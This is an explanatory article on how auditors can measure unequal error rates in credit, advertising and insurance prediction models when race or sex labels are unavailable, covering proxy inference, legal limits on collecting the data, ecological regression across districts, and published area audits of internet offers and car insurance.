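# Auditing behavioural prediction models for unequal errors when protected attributes are unavailable

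## Error rates, calibration and missing group labels

A behavioural prediction model estimates the probability that a person will take some action, such as clicking an advertisement, buying a product, defaulting on a loan or cancelling a subscription. Banks, shops and advertising platforms use these probabilities to decide who sees an offer and who gets credit. Every such model makes mistakes, which may affect some groups more than others. In principle, an auditor can check this by grouping people by race, sex, age or disability and counting the mistakes in each group. These traits are called protected attributes because law or ethics restricts unequal treatment based on them. But the company running the model often does not know them, and an outside auditor usually knows less than the company.

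Auditors who lack group labels rely on indirect evidence. They compare districts or hours of the day, infer race from names and addresses, change a model's inputs and record the new output, or buy pairs of advertisements and look at who sees them. How much these methods can establish about real groups depends on what the auditor is trying to measure, so this section begins with the measures.

### From a score to a treatment

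A predicted probability can harm people only when someone acts on it. The simplest way to act on it is to set a threshold. For example, a lender might mail a credit offer to everyone whose predicted chance of responding is above 15%. The model flags these people as likely to respond, and the lender sends nothing to the rest.

Online advertising mostly works by auction, without a fixed cut-off. When a page loads, the platform multiplies each advertiser's bid for a click by the predicted chance that this user will click, and the highest product wins the slot (real platforms add other terms, such as a quality score). Suppose a lender bids $2 per click and a shoe shop bids $1. If the predicted chance of a click is 3% for the loan and 5% for the shoes, the lender's bid is worth 6 cents against the shop's 5, and the user sees the loan. If the model's estimate for the loan is too low, at 2%, the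 lender's bid is worth only 4 cents and the user sees the shoes. The predicted chance an ad needs to win therefore depends on rival bids and changes with every page.

Whether a missed person or a wrongly flagged one is harmed depends on what happens to the people the model flags. When they receive something people want, like a credit offer or a job advertisement, the harm falls on those who would have responded but never saw it, and they rarely find out. When the model predicts default or fraud, flagged people are refused or charged more, so the harm falls on those wrongly flagged. Some offers are also bad for the people who receive them. Kim, Andreeva and Rovatsos (2023) warn in *The Double-Edged Sword of Big Data and Information Technology for the Disadvantaged* that predatory lenders could use detailed bank data to target customers who cannot afford the repayments.

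The false positive rate is the share of people the model flags as likely to act, among those who would not act. The false negative rate is the share of people the model fails to flag, among those who would act. An error-rate gap is the difference between two groups in one of these rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members who take the predicted action. Because the false negative rate is calculated only among people who would act, a lower base rate does not by itself raise it.

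### An invented lender

A hypothetical lender has 2,000 users, half in group A and half in group B, and a model that flags those likely to respond to a credit offer. The lender once sent the offer to all 2,000, so it knows who responds. Without such a trial, it could not compute the false negative rate directly, because it would not know whether users who never saw the offer would have responded. Similarly, a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

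| Invented example | Group A | Group B | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Responders | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Responders flagged | 150 | 60 | 210 |
| Responders missed | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Non-responders | 800 | 900 | 1,700 |
| Non-responders flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Base rate | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 40% | 30% |

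In this invented example, the false positive rate is 10% in both groups, but the false negative rate is 25% in group A and 40% in group B. A willing customer in group B is therefore 15 percentage points more likely never to hear of the offer. This gap doesn't show up in overall accuracy, which is 87% in both groups (870 of 1,000 people classified correctly).

Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, define the same quantity in terms of hits instead of misses, as the true positive rate disparity:

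$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=\oplus \mid S=1, Y=\oplus) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=\oplus \mid S=0, Y=\oplus)$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the model's flag, $Y$ is what the person actually does, $S$ is the group, and $\oplus$ means "acts" or "flagged as likely to act". With group A as $S=1$, the invented lender's figure is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15, the same 15 points. Their list of measures also includes demographic disparity, which ignores what people would have done and compares only the share of each group that the model flags. The invented lender flags 230 people in group A and 150 in group B, a difference of 8 points.

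American discrimination law has mostly relied on the share of each group selected. A practice has a disparate impact if it is neutral on its face but works against a protected group, and under a common rule of thumb a group's selection rate is suspect when it is below 80% of another group's. The invented lender fails that test, since 15% is only 65% of 23%. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, also prefer shares to error rates, because shares are more clearly connected to what happens to people, though they cite a description of the 80% rule as a "crude test". They also report some scholars' view that error rates are better for diagnosis than as a target, which seems fair. But a difference in shares mixes the model's mistakes with the difference in base rates, so a lender can always point to the base rates.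 That defence is harder to make for a difference in false negative rates, because they count only people who would have said yes.

Calibration is a separate property. It is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies: of the people who score 20%, about 20% act. Höltgen and Oliver write this for a model $f$ and a group $\mathcal{G}$ as

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)=v,\ X\in\mathcal{G}] = v \quad \text{for every score } v,$$

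where $X$ stands for a person's inputs and $Y$ is 1 if the person acts and 0 if not. It follows, by averaging over the scores, that the mean prediction in the group equals the group's base rate.

Calibration on the whole population is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because calibrated models can flag very different shares of that population. Höltgen and Oliver give a toy case with four equally common types of person, whose true chances of acting are 40%, 40%, 55% and 70%. They describe three models that are all calibrated on this population. The first predicts 45% for the first three types and 70% for the fourth. The second predicts 47.5% for the first and third types and 55% for the second and fourth. The third predicts the average, 51.25%, for everyone. With a cut-off of 50%, the first model flags a quarter of the population, the second flags half, and the third flags everyone. When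 base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model that is calibrated within each group generally cannot have equal error rates across them.

An auditor without group labels sees only the last column of the table, which gives a false negative rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 10%. The auditor cannot tell that the 30% is an average of 25% for one group and 40% for the other. They can still divide users into segments using data they do hold, such as district or hour of the day. They can also use a proxy, an observed variable that stands in for a protected attribute because the two are statistically related. The best-known proxy method for race among American lenders is BISG (Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding), which estimates probabilities of race from surname and home area.

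### Leaving the attribute out of the model

A lender might reply that no audit is needed, because its model has no race or sex among its inputs and so cannot treat people differently on those grounds. Researchers know this idea as fairness through unawareness. One line of probability shows what is wrong with it. Let $X$ be the inputs and $S$ the deleted attribute. The best possible prediction from $X$ alone is

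$$P(Y=1\mid X=x) = \sum_s P(Y=1\mid X=x, S=s)\, P(S=s\mid X=x).$$

The last factor is the probability that a person with these inputs belongs to group $s$. So if a model predicts well from the remaining inputs, its scores implicitly include an estimate of group membership. The influence of $S$ disappears only if the inputs are unrelated to group membership, or if people with the same inputs behave the same way regardless of group.

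The effect can be large. Suppose that 900 of the invented lender's group A users and 100 of its group B users live in a northern district, that everybody else lives in the south, and that within each group the district makes no difference to who responds. A new, cruder model with district as its only input would predict 19% in the north (190 responders among 1,000 people) and 11% in the south. With a cut-off of 15%, the lender mails only the north, so it misses 10% of the willing customers in group A and 90% of those in group B. The model has these false negative rates even though it is exactly calibrated in both districts and never had the group as an input.

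How much information real inputs carry about group membership is an empirical question. Bank transactions seem to carry a lot. Kim and colleagues studied roughly 100,000 applicants to a British lender that makes small loans, mainly to public-sector workers, and more than 180 million transactions from their current accounts. The lender records sex for identity checks but does not use it in credit decisions, so the researchers could test predictions against its records. Classifiers trained on measures of financial behaviour built from the transactions predicted protected characteristics with very high accuracy. When the researchers clustered customers by financial behaviour alone, as marketing departments do, the clusters also differed in their mix of sensitive characteristics.

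Women made up 74% of the applicants, so always predicting "woman" would be 74% accurate, and an accuracy figure for sex is meaningful only to the extent that it exceeds that. The researchers also inferred disability from the transactions, which makes it partly circular to predict disability from behaviour in the same accounts. Predicting sex is a cleaner test because the lender recorded it separately.

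A model can make unequal errors across groups even when its inputs contain no information about group membership. Training minimises total error, which, as Kim and colleagues point out, favours fitting the majority. If a smaller group behaves differently from the majority given the same inputs, the model will tend to make more mistakes about the smaller group.

Leaving out the protected attribute can still help. Höltgen and Oliver tested models with and without it on multiple datasets and found that omitting it could narrow the gap between groups in the share of people flagged, with almost no loss of accuracy. The explanation is model multiplicity, which means that many different models fit the same data about equally well, so there is often a model that doesn't use sex and is about as accurate as one that does. They apply this to an Austrian algorithm for allocating job training to unemployed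 people, which used gender as an input. Officials defended it by saying that the predictions reflected people's actual chances in the labour market, but Höltgen and Oliver find that a model without gender would have performed as well and treated the groups more equally.

But they needed to know people's gender to find that out. A company can drop an attribute from its model and still keep it in its records. If it drops the attribute from both, it has no direct way to tell whether dropping it from the model worked.

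### Why the labels are missing

In American consumer credit, group labels are missing partly because the law restricts what creditors may ask. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids discrimination in credit, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal regulator that administers it through Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a creditor may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, a list that does not include age or disability.

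The ban has exceptions. For loans secured on the applicant's home, lenders must request this kind of information so that regulators can monitor compliance. Under a separate set of rules, some lenders must also collect it for the owners of small businesses, although a May 2026 rule narrowed the scope of that requirement, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. A creditor may also ask for the information to test its own compliance, but it must tell the applicant why it is asking, that answering is optional, and that the law forbids it to discriminate on the basis of the answer or a refusal to answer. If it plans to infer missing answers from the applicant's appearance or surname, it must disclose that too. Auditors therefore often have recorded race and sex for mortgages, but usually not for credit cards or car loans.

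*Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) describes the ban as a way to prevent intentional discrimination, since a loan officer who does not know an applicant's race cannot act on it. The ban made good sense as a safeguard against prejudiced loan officers, but it works less well against a model that can infer race from a bank statement.

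In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the processing of special categories of personal data, which are listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*. The list covers data about a person's health, genes, race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as biometric data used to identify someone. Ethnicity and health are therefore harder to audit for than sex and age, which are not on the list and which a European company can hold under the ordinary rules for personal data.

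Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act made a narrow exception for providers of high-risk AI systems, a legal class that includes credit scoring of individuals. It allowed them to process special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a in July 2026. The exception now also covers deployers, the organisations that use a system someone else built, and AI systems outside the high-risk class. Ordinary behavioural prediction models, such as one that predicts who clicks on shoe advertisements, are not high-risk, so the old exception did not cover them.

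Processing must be strictly necessary, a standard that the final agreement reinstated, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The company must show that it could not correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must limit re-use and access, record why it needed the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It may not share the data with other parties or give them access, which appears to exclude an independent auditor. For the systems newly covered, Article 4a also states that it creates no duty to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems have such duties under the Act, but the Omnibus has postponed the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports.

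Even where a company may lawfully ask about protected attributes, people may decline to answer. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate* gives the example of sexual orientation, which some people have good reason to keep private, so voluntary answers come from an unrepresentative sample. Such a sample can add noise to the measured error rates and can even reverse the gap between groups. Suppose everybody in the invented lender's group A states their group, but in group B only 50 of the 60 flagged responders and 10 of the 40 missed responders do, perhaps because the flagged responders became customers and filled in a profile. The lender would then compute a false negative rate of 10 in 60, or 17%, for group B, against 25% for group A, although group B's true rate is 40%.

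One proposed remedy is multi-party computation, a cryptographic method in which several parties jointly calculate a result, such as an error rate by ethnicity, without seeing each other's data. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) examines whether people would accept this method for monitoring automated hiring. The method does not help if too few people take part, or if those who do are unrepresentative.

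Fabris and colleagues also describe caution inside companies, including a habit of collecting as little personal data as possible, which privacy rules encourage, and a fear of bad press that makes firms inclined to do nothing. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) notes earlier findings that organisations with no legal duty to assess fairness may avoid doing so because a discovered disparity could add to their liability.

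### What practitioners report

Fabris and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of industry professionals in which most respondents wanted tools for auditing fairness without individual-level demographic data. More recent interviews suggest that demand for such tools depends heavily on whether the law requires a company to test.

Yan and colleagues interviewed 11 engineers and researchers at seven large technology companies, each serving over a billion customers a year. The interviewees build recommender systems, the models that choose which products or posts a user sees. They struggled to define fairness in their setting, since a recommender serves both buyers and sellers, and a change that helps small sellers may give buyers worse results. They had little time for fairness work, and technical, legal and fairness staff lacked a common vocabulary. Systems that learn from their own output posed another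 difficulty, because users react only to what the system shows them, and those reactions become the next round of training data. Because the sample is small and the interviews date from 2022, they are better evidence of the kinds of obstacle than of how common each one is today.

Practice at banks looks quite different. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators in American finance, after approaching more than 100. Every interviewee at an institution covered by fair lending law described a dedicated compliance unit. A typical process begins by rating a model's risk, with models closer to the consumer rated as riskier. Staff then review the inputs one at a time, first judging whether each has an intuitive link to creditworthiness, then testing whether it correlates strongly with a protected attribute. One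 interviewee described sorting variables into green, yellow and red lists, with red ones banned from models. Models for approving or pricing loans, which carry the most risk, also get a disparate-impact review.

Reviewing variables one at a time is a weak defence against what Kim and colleagues found, since many inputs that each correlate only slightly with sex may together predict it well. The disparate-impact review examines the model's results as a whole, but it needs group labels, which lenders generally have to infer outside mortgage lending. Black and colleagues report that, beyond a common minimum, methods varied widely between firms. Fair lending law also applies only to the lenders and does not cover the vendors of credit scores.

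Black and colleagues' most useful finding is probably their explanation of why banks do compliance work. American employment law relies almost entirely on individual complaints, but financial regulators can send examiners into a bank whether or not anyone suspects discrimination. The interviews suggested that these examinations are the main reason banks do the work. People interviewed about this may flatter their employers. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), a separate interview study of software practitioners, acknowledges that volunteers tend to be more interested in fairness than their colleagues and may overstate what they do. That caveat applies at least as strongly to compliance staff. However, Black and colleagues also interviewed regulators and vendors, who have less reason to make the banks look good.

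### The American retreat from disparate impact

The federal government has since begun to dismantle the system that Black and colleagues described. Since 1977, Regulation B had contained an "effects test", its name for disparate-impact liability. In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to remove disparate impact from guidance, regulation and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a final rule that deletes the effects test and states that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The rule took effect on 21 July.

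Enforcement had already changed by then. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB told Congress in the spring that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was instead looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has dropped disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair lending examinations. If examinations kept the testing going, testing should decline, though it is too early for anyone to have measured that. The rule kept the ban on asking applicants about race or sex, so a credit card lender still may not collect these labels in most circumstances and now has less reason to estimate them.

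The retreat is incomplete, because the Fair Housing Act and some state laws still support disparate-impact claims over home loans. In *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), Consumer Finance Monitor expects the rule to matter most for credit cards, car finance, and personal and other unsecured loans. These are largely the products for which lenders have no record of race or sex.

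The rule also may not stand. Black and colleagues observe that it leaves open whether the statute prohibits disparate impact, and that courts have consistently found that it does. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued over the rule in Washington in May 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. Written arguments in the trial court run until 12 January 2027, and the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a second suit, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group filed in October.

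New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and in September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike it down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

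## Comparing error rates between places

A credit card company that is not allowed to ask customers about their race still has their addresses. An auditor can combine these with official statistics on who lives in each neighbourhood to test whether a model makes mistakes more often in neighbourhoods where more members of a group live. Drawing a conclusion about the group itself requires an assumption that the auditor usually cannot check.

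### How an area audit works

The auditor starts by placing each user in a census area. For The Markup's *How We Uncovered Disparities in Internet Deals* (2022), a news investigation of American internet providers, reporters entered the coordinates of each address into a Census Bureau tool that returned its block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people. They then used the bureau's American Community Survey to assign each address the percentage of its block group's residents who are non-Hispanic White. This method doesn't label individuals by race, and neighbours of different races in the same block group are assigned the same percentage.

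The auditor next chooses how large the areas should be. Smaller areas tend to be less mixed, which is why estimates from voting precincts are usually better than estimates from counties, according to *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026). But a small area may contain only a few people who took the predicted action. Sometimes the data's publisher has already chosen the size. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes how Chicago, which publishes about 200 million ride-hailing trips, protects riders by rounding times to 15 minutes and locations to a census tract, or to a larger community area when a combination is rare.

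Trip data raise another difficulty because a pick-up point is often not the rider's home. *Disparities in ridesourcing demand for mobility resilience* (2020), a study of ride-hailing in Chicago during rail disruptions, uses the demographics of the surrounding area because nobody publishes those of the riders. In such data, a commuter who calls a car from a downtown office counts as a downtown resident.

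Once every user has been assigned to an area, the auditor computes the error rates in each area, then compares areas of different demographic composition. The Markup sorted the addresses in each city into quarters by the White share of their block group and compared the top and bottom quarters. An auditor with many areas can also plot the error rate against composition and fit a line.

### Mixed areas hide part of the gap

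Suppose the invented lender's users live in two districts, North and South, that are less segregated than those in the earlier example. Suppose also that the district itself has no effect, so in both districts the groups keep their earlier base rates (20% for A, 10% for B) and false negative rates (25% for A, 40% for B).

| Invented example | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Group A users | 800 | 200 |
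| Group B users | 200 | 800 |
| Group A responders | 160 | 40 |
| Group B responders | 20 | 80 |
| All responders | 180 | 120 |
| Responders missed | 48 | 42 |
| False negative rate | 26.7% | 35.0% |

The true gap between the groups is 15 percentage points, but the districts differ by only 8.3. Each district's rate is an average over both groups, so mixing pulls the two rates together. If $x_N$ and $x_S$ are group A's shares of the responders in North and South, and $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the groups' false negative rates, then

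$$m_S - m_N = (x_N - x_S)(m_B - m_A).$$

Group A makes up 0.889 of the responders in North and 0.333 in South. Dividing 8.3 points by the difference between these shares, 0.556, recovers the 15 points.

The census, however, gives shares of residents, which are 0.8 and 0.2. Dividing by their difference, 0.6, gives 13.9 points, which is slightly too low. The error can be much larger when the people being studied differ a lot from the area's residents. *Ecological Regression and Voting Rights* (Freedman, Klein and colleagues, 1990) reports that Hispanic people were 28% of the population of Los Angeles County in 1980 but only 15% of its voting-age citizens.

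The auditor can estimate the responder shares from data they already have. In the invented example, 18% of users respond in North and 12% in South. A straight line through these rates, plotted against group A's share of residents, predicts 20% for a district with only group A and 10% for one with only group B. These are the true base rates, and combining them with the census shares gives responder shares of 0.889 and 0.333. This works only because each group's base rate is the same in both districts, which the auditor must also assume.

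### Two explanations for the same districts

Now suppose group membership makes no difference to the errors. The model misses 26.7% of all responders in North and 35.0% in South, perhaps because the lender has less data on people in South. The auditor's figures are the same as before, but group A's false negative rate is now 28.3%, because most of its responders live in North, and group B's is 33.3%. The true gap between the groups is 5 percentage points, but an auditor who divides the difference between the places by 0.556 will report 15.

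The ecological fallacy is the mistake of reading a relationship between areas as a relationship between individuals. Robinson's classic 1950 paper, *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, compared the two using the 1930 US census. Among individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203. The correlation between the percentage of people who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate was 0.773 across states and 0.946 across the nine census divisions.

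Robinson's second example is more worrying for an auditor, because the correlation changes sign. Immigrants were more often illiterate than people born in the United States, so the correlation between being an immigrant and being illiterate was positive among individuals, at 0.118. But across the nine divisions it was −0.619, because immigrants had settled mostly in parts of the country where illiteracy was low. An auditor who compares districts could likewise misidentify which group the model serves badly.

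Robinson concluded that correlations between areas cannot stand in for correlations between individuals. The statistician Leo Goodman replied in 1953 that under certain conditions an analyst can still recover the group rates. Goodman's regression fits a line across many areas,

$$m_g = m_B + (m_A - m_B)\,x_g + e_g,$$

where $m_g$ is the error rate in area $g$, $x_g$ is group A's share of the people counted there, and $e_g$ is random variation. The height of the line at $x_g = 0$ estimates group B's rate, and its height at $x_g = 1$ estimates group A's. For the invented districts, the line gives 40% and 25%.

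Freedman and colleagues' constancy assumption is that each group's rate is the same in every area, apart from random variation. Kuriwaki and McCartan's slightly weaker version lets a group's rate vary between areas, as long as the variation is unrelated to the area's composition or population. For the lender, this would mean that group A's customers in mostly-A districts are missed about as often as group A's customers elsewhere. This is unlikely to hold if, for example, richer members of group A live in the mostly-A districts and the model is more accurate for richer people.

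Freedman and colleagues showed how much the estimates depend on the assumption in a lawsuit over voting districts in Los Angeles, in which they worked for the defendant, the county. The plaintiffs used Goodman's regression to argue that Hispanic and other voters backed different candidates. Freedman and colleagues compared it with a "neighborhood model", which assumes that the two groups behave alike within each precinct. One version of this model fits the same line to the same data as Goodman's regression. For a precinct with 50 Hispanic and 450 other registered voters, both methods predicted 42.5 votes for a Hispanic candidate for sheriff, but Goodman's regression attributed 9.2 of them to Hispanic voters and the neighbourhood model attributed 4.25.

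Party registration, which was known for each group, provided a check on both methods. Among Hispanic registrants, 66.8% were Democrats, compared with 53.5% of other registrants, a gap of 13.3 points. Goodman's regression estimated the gap at 30.4 points and the neighbourhood model at 6.5. The regression overestimated it because people of both groups were more likely to be Democrats in heavily Hispanic precincts, and it attributed the whole difference between precincts to ethnicity. It also estimated one candidate's support among Hispanic voters at 231%, which is clearly impossible, but most wrong estimates look plausible.

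Zax (2018), in *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity*, argues that data can be used to distinguish the two explanations. If the groups differ and their rates also change steadily with an area's composition, the area rates will generally follow a curve. If the groups behave alike within each area and their shared rate changes steadily, the area rates follow a straight line. A curve is then evidence against the neighbourhood model. The test is useful with hundreds of areas, but a straight line does not distinguish the explanations, because constant group rates also produce one. A curve is also inconclusive if the shared rate might change unevenly from one kind of area to another. An auditor with only two districts cannot run the test.

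Goodman's regression can be more accurate when the auditor adjusts for other features of the areas, such as income or distance from a city. The condition then needs to hold only among areas where those features are similar. Kuriwaki and McCartan tested this on 5.1 million registered voters in North Carolina, where the state records both race and party. The true share of registered Democrats was 54.3 points higher among Black voters than among White voters. A popular refinement of Goodman's method, which keeps estimates between 0 and 100%, put the difference at 72 points. Adjusting for education, income, age and location removed about 6 points of the error. The drawback of adjusting is that features that predict composition very well leave little difference between areas for the regression to use.

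In both tests, the regression exaggerated the difference between groups. Auditors should not assume that a prediction model's errors will follow the same pattern as party registration, because the errors could easily vary with composition in the opposite direction. Without either assumption, the invented districts' totals are compatible with a much wider range of gaps than 5 to 15 points.

### Wrong locations, small counts and unsegregated traits

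Many online services have no street address for a user and estimate location from the IP address. The estimate can be far off because mobile and company networks may route traffic through another city, and users of a virtual private network can appear to be almost anywhere. Suppose the invented lender's prediction errors depend only on group, and its location data put one user in five, chosen at random, in the wrong district. The measured difference between the districts falls from 8.3 points to 4.9. An auditor who doesn't know that users were misplaced and divides 4.9 by 0.556 will report a gap of 8.8 points.

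People who move create a similar problem. Their billing address may be years out of date, and so may the census figures for their new address. The Markup combined internet offers from 2022 with population figures from surveys between 2015 and 2019. Zax notes the same problem in studies that combine election results with a census from a different year. Random errors in composition usually flatten the fitted line and make the gap look smaller. Errors are more harmful in a district that is changing quickly, where the newcomers may belong mostly to one group.

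Small counts are a more basic limit, because a false negative rate is calculated only from responders, who may be a small fraction of the users. The invented districts have 180 and 120 responders. The standard error of the 8.3-point difference, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is about 5.5 points, so the auditor could not rule out that the districts have equal rates. Dividing by 0.556 increases both the difference and its standard error, to 15 points and 9.8 points. With group labels for the same 300 people, the standard error would be 5.8 points, and the 15-point difference would be clearly distinguishable from zero. Mixed areas therefore make the estimate less precise, even when the correction is exactly right.

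Comparing districts becomes impractical when a trait is spread evenly across them, as sex usually is. If women make up 49% of responders in one district and 52% in another, a 15-point gap between the sexes appears as a difference of only 0.45 points. To recover the gap, the auditor would have to divide by 0.03, which multiplies any error in that difference by about 33. Kuriwaki and McCartan give the same reason for distrusting estimates of how men and women vote that are based on geographic data. Age is somewhat more promising because student quarters and retirement towns have unusual age mixes, but most districts contain people of every age. Disability also varies between areas, but often together with age and poverty, which may themselves affect a model's errors.

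Even for ethnicity, how well the comparison works depends on the place. *Mitigating Spatial Disparity in Urban Prediction Using Residual-Aware Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* (2025) tests forecasts of ride-hailing demand in Chicago, citing the city's heavy segregation as the reason for studying it. In North Carolina, by contrast, no precinct is more than 27% Hispanic, so any estimate for Hispanic voters extrapolates far beyond the data. Surnames can add information where areas are too mixed, as in BISG. Some countries lack the necessary census figures. France's census, for instance, asks about nationality and country of birth but not about race.

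### Audits of internet offers and car insurance

Outside auditors rarely know who would have clicked, bought or repaid, so published area audits mostly compare offers and prices. The Markup collected about 1.15 million internet offers from AT&T, Verizon, CenturyLink and EarthLink in 45 American cities during 2022, after sampling a tenth of the addresses in each block group. The companies generally charged the same base price across a city for very different speeds. The reporters called an offer slow if it was below 25 megabits per second. They counted a disparity when the share of slow offers differed by at least 5 percentage points between the quarter of addresses in the least White areas and the quarter in the most White areas. They avoided the usual significance tests because neighbouring addresses often get the same offer, so they are not independent.

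Racial disparities appeared in 66% of the 32 cities where the comparison was possible. In Oklahoma City, AT&T offered slow internet service to 51% of addresses in the least White areas and 11% in the most White areas. Disparities between poorer and richer areas appeared in 92% of 38 cities.

The Markup then adjusted for population density, the number of competitors and the share of households that already had broadband. Disparities by income remained in 26 of the 38 cities, but those by race remained in only 10 of the 32. Its conclusion that the disparities remained "in most cases" is therefore right about income but too strong about race. Broadband take-up was the adjustment that most often mattered for race, but it is questionable because people offered only slow service have less reason to subscribe, so low take-up may partly result from the slow offers.

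None of the companies disputed that they charged the same for different speeds. AT&T called the analysis "fundamentally flawed" because it left out the company's low-cost plans and a federal subsidy of $30 a month for poorer households. Verizon referred questions to a trade association, which replied that old networks can cost more to run than new ones. CenturyLink's parent company denied considering race and called the method deeply flawed, but did not say what was wrong with it. EarthLink did not respond. AT&T's objection is relevant to what poor households pay, but it does not explain why particular areas had the slow lines.

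Car insurance relates more directly to prediction errors, because insurers set premiums by predicting what a driver's claims will cost. In Britain, the charity Citizens Advice made 649 test enquiries with six invented customers in eight postcodes. Insurance Post's *Citizens Advice sounds alarm on car insurance ethnicity penalty* reports that quotes were at least £280 a year higher where more than half of residents were from ethnic minorities. Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance* describes a later test in which the BBC's investigations unit, BBC Verify, used one driver profile at 6,000 addresses across England. Quotes were a third higher in some of the areas with the largest minority populations, and according to Motor Finance Online the difference persisted where accident and crime levels were similar. The insurers' trade body replied that ethnicity is not a factor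 in pricing.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British financial regulator, matched 6 million policies, with the predicted and actual cost of claims, to ethnicity figures for areas of 1,000 to 3,000 residents. It concluded that differences in risk between areas "overwhelmingly" explained the differences in price. *FCA Links Car Insurance 'Ethnicity Penalty' To Claims Rates* (Croucher, 2025) dates this finding to December 2025. Actual claims are a far better check than the crime and accident figures available to journalists, so this is stronger evidence on whether insurers overcharge minority areas relative to cost. The data cannot show whether insurers overcharge minority drivers within an area, because the ethnicity figures describe residents, not policyholders.

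ProPublica's 2017 audit of American car insurers, *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas*, reached a different result. It compared premiums with insurers' payouts in California, Illinois, Texas and Missouri. Some large insurers charged minority neighbourhoods up to 30% more than other areas with similar accident costs. Insurance Journal (2017) reports that the industry and the insurance regulators of California and Illinois rejected the analysis, mainly because it relied on a single example driver. Using one driver isolates the effect of the address, but the objection has some force because payouts in an area come from all its drivers, who may be quite unlike the example.

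### When the place itself is what matters

Findings about places can easily be misreported as findings about people. *As Extreme Weather Worsens, Black and Hispanic Homeowners Are Paying More* (Green, 2026) covers a report on home insurance in Florida. The headline refers to Hispanic homeowners, but the figure of $5,014 more a year is for residents of predominantly Hispanic communities, and some Hispanic homeowners live elsewhere.

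Drawing conclusions about groups from data about places is less risky when a company treats everyone at an address alike. An internet line is slow whoever lives in the house, and an insurer that raises prices for a postcode raises them for every driver there with the same details. The neighbourhood model is close to true by design for that part of the treatment. The auditor can estimate what each group typically gets without Goodman's regression, by averaging over areas, weighted by how many of the group's members live in each. Some error remains if groups live on different streets within an area, and The Markup found that offers varied within block groups.

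A gap between places can also be grounds for complaint in itself. If the invented lender misses 35% of willing customers in South and 26.7% in North, people in South get worse service whichever explanation is true. The remedy, however, depends on the explanation. Better data on South would help if the district is the cause, but might do little if the model misreads group B everywhere.

The Markup made this kind of comparison using historical maps. In the 1930s, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal body, graded neighbourhoods for mortgage lending and marked some as "hazardous", partly because of their residents' race. In all 22 cities with usable maps, at least one provider made slow offers more often in the "hazardous" areas than in the best-graded ones, and in 13 of those cities the disparity remained after the adjustments. This finding does not depend on data about who lives in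 those areas now.

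## Comparing error rates between times of day

Districts are of little use for comparing errors by sex, because men and women mostly live in the same ones. But men and women keep somewhat different hours, and almost every online service records when its users click, call or pay. An auditor can sort these events by hour and compare the model's errors at night with its errors in the afternoon. The result is harder to link to particular groups than a comparison of districts, because no census records who shops online at each hour.

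### What people's hours reveal about them

Several weeks of phone records can reveal a lot about a person. In *Modeling the Temporal Nature of Human Behavior for Demographics Prediction*, Felbo, Sundsøy and colleagues (2015) analysed 14 weeks of calls and texts by about 150,000 people in a Western European country. For each person and week, they built grids with a row for each day and a column for each hour. The grids held the number of calls, texts and different contacts and the total length of calls, separated into incoming and outgoing activity, but no locations.

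A neural network trained on these grids, with a second classifier to combine the weeks, predicted sex with 79.7% accuracy. Always guessing the more common sex would have been right 56.3% of the time. For three age bands (18–39, 40–49, and 50 and over), accuracy was 63.1%, against 35.7% for always guessing the largest band.

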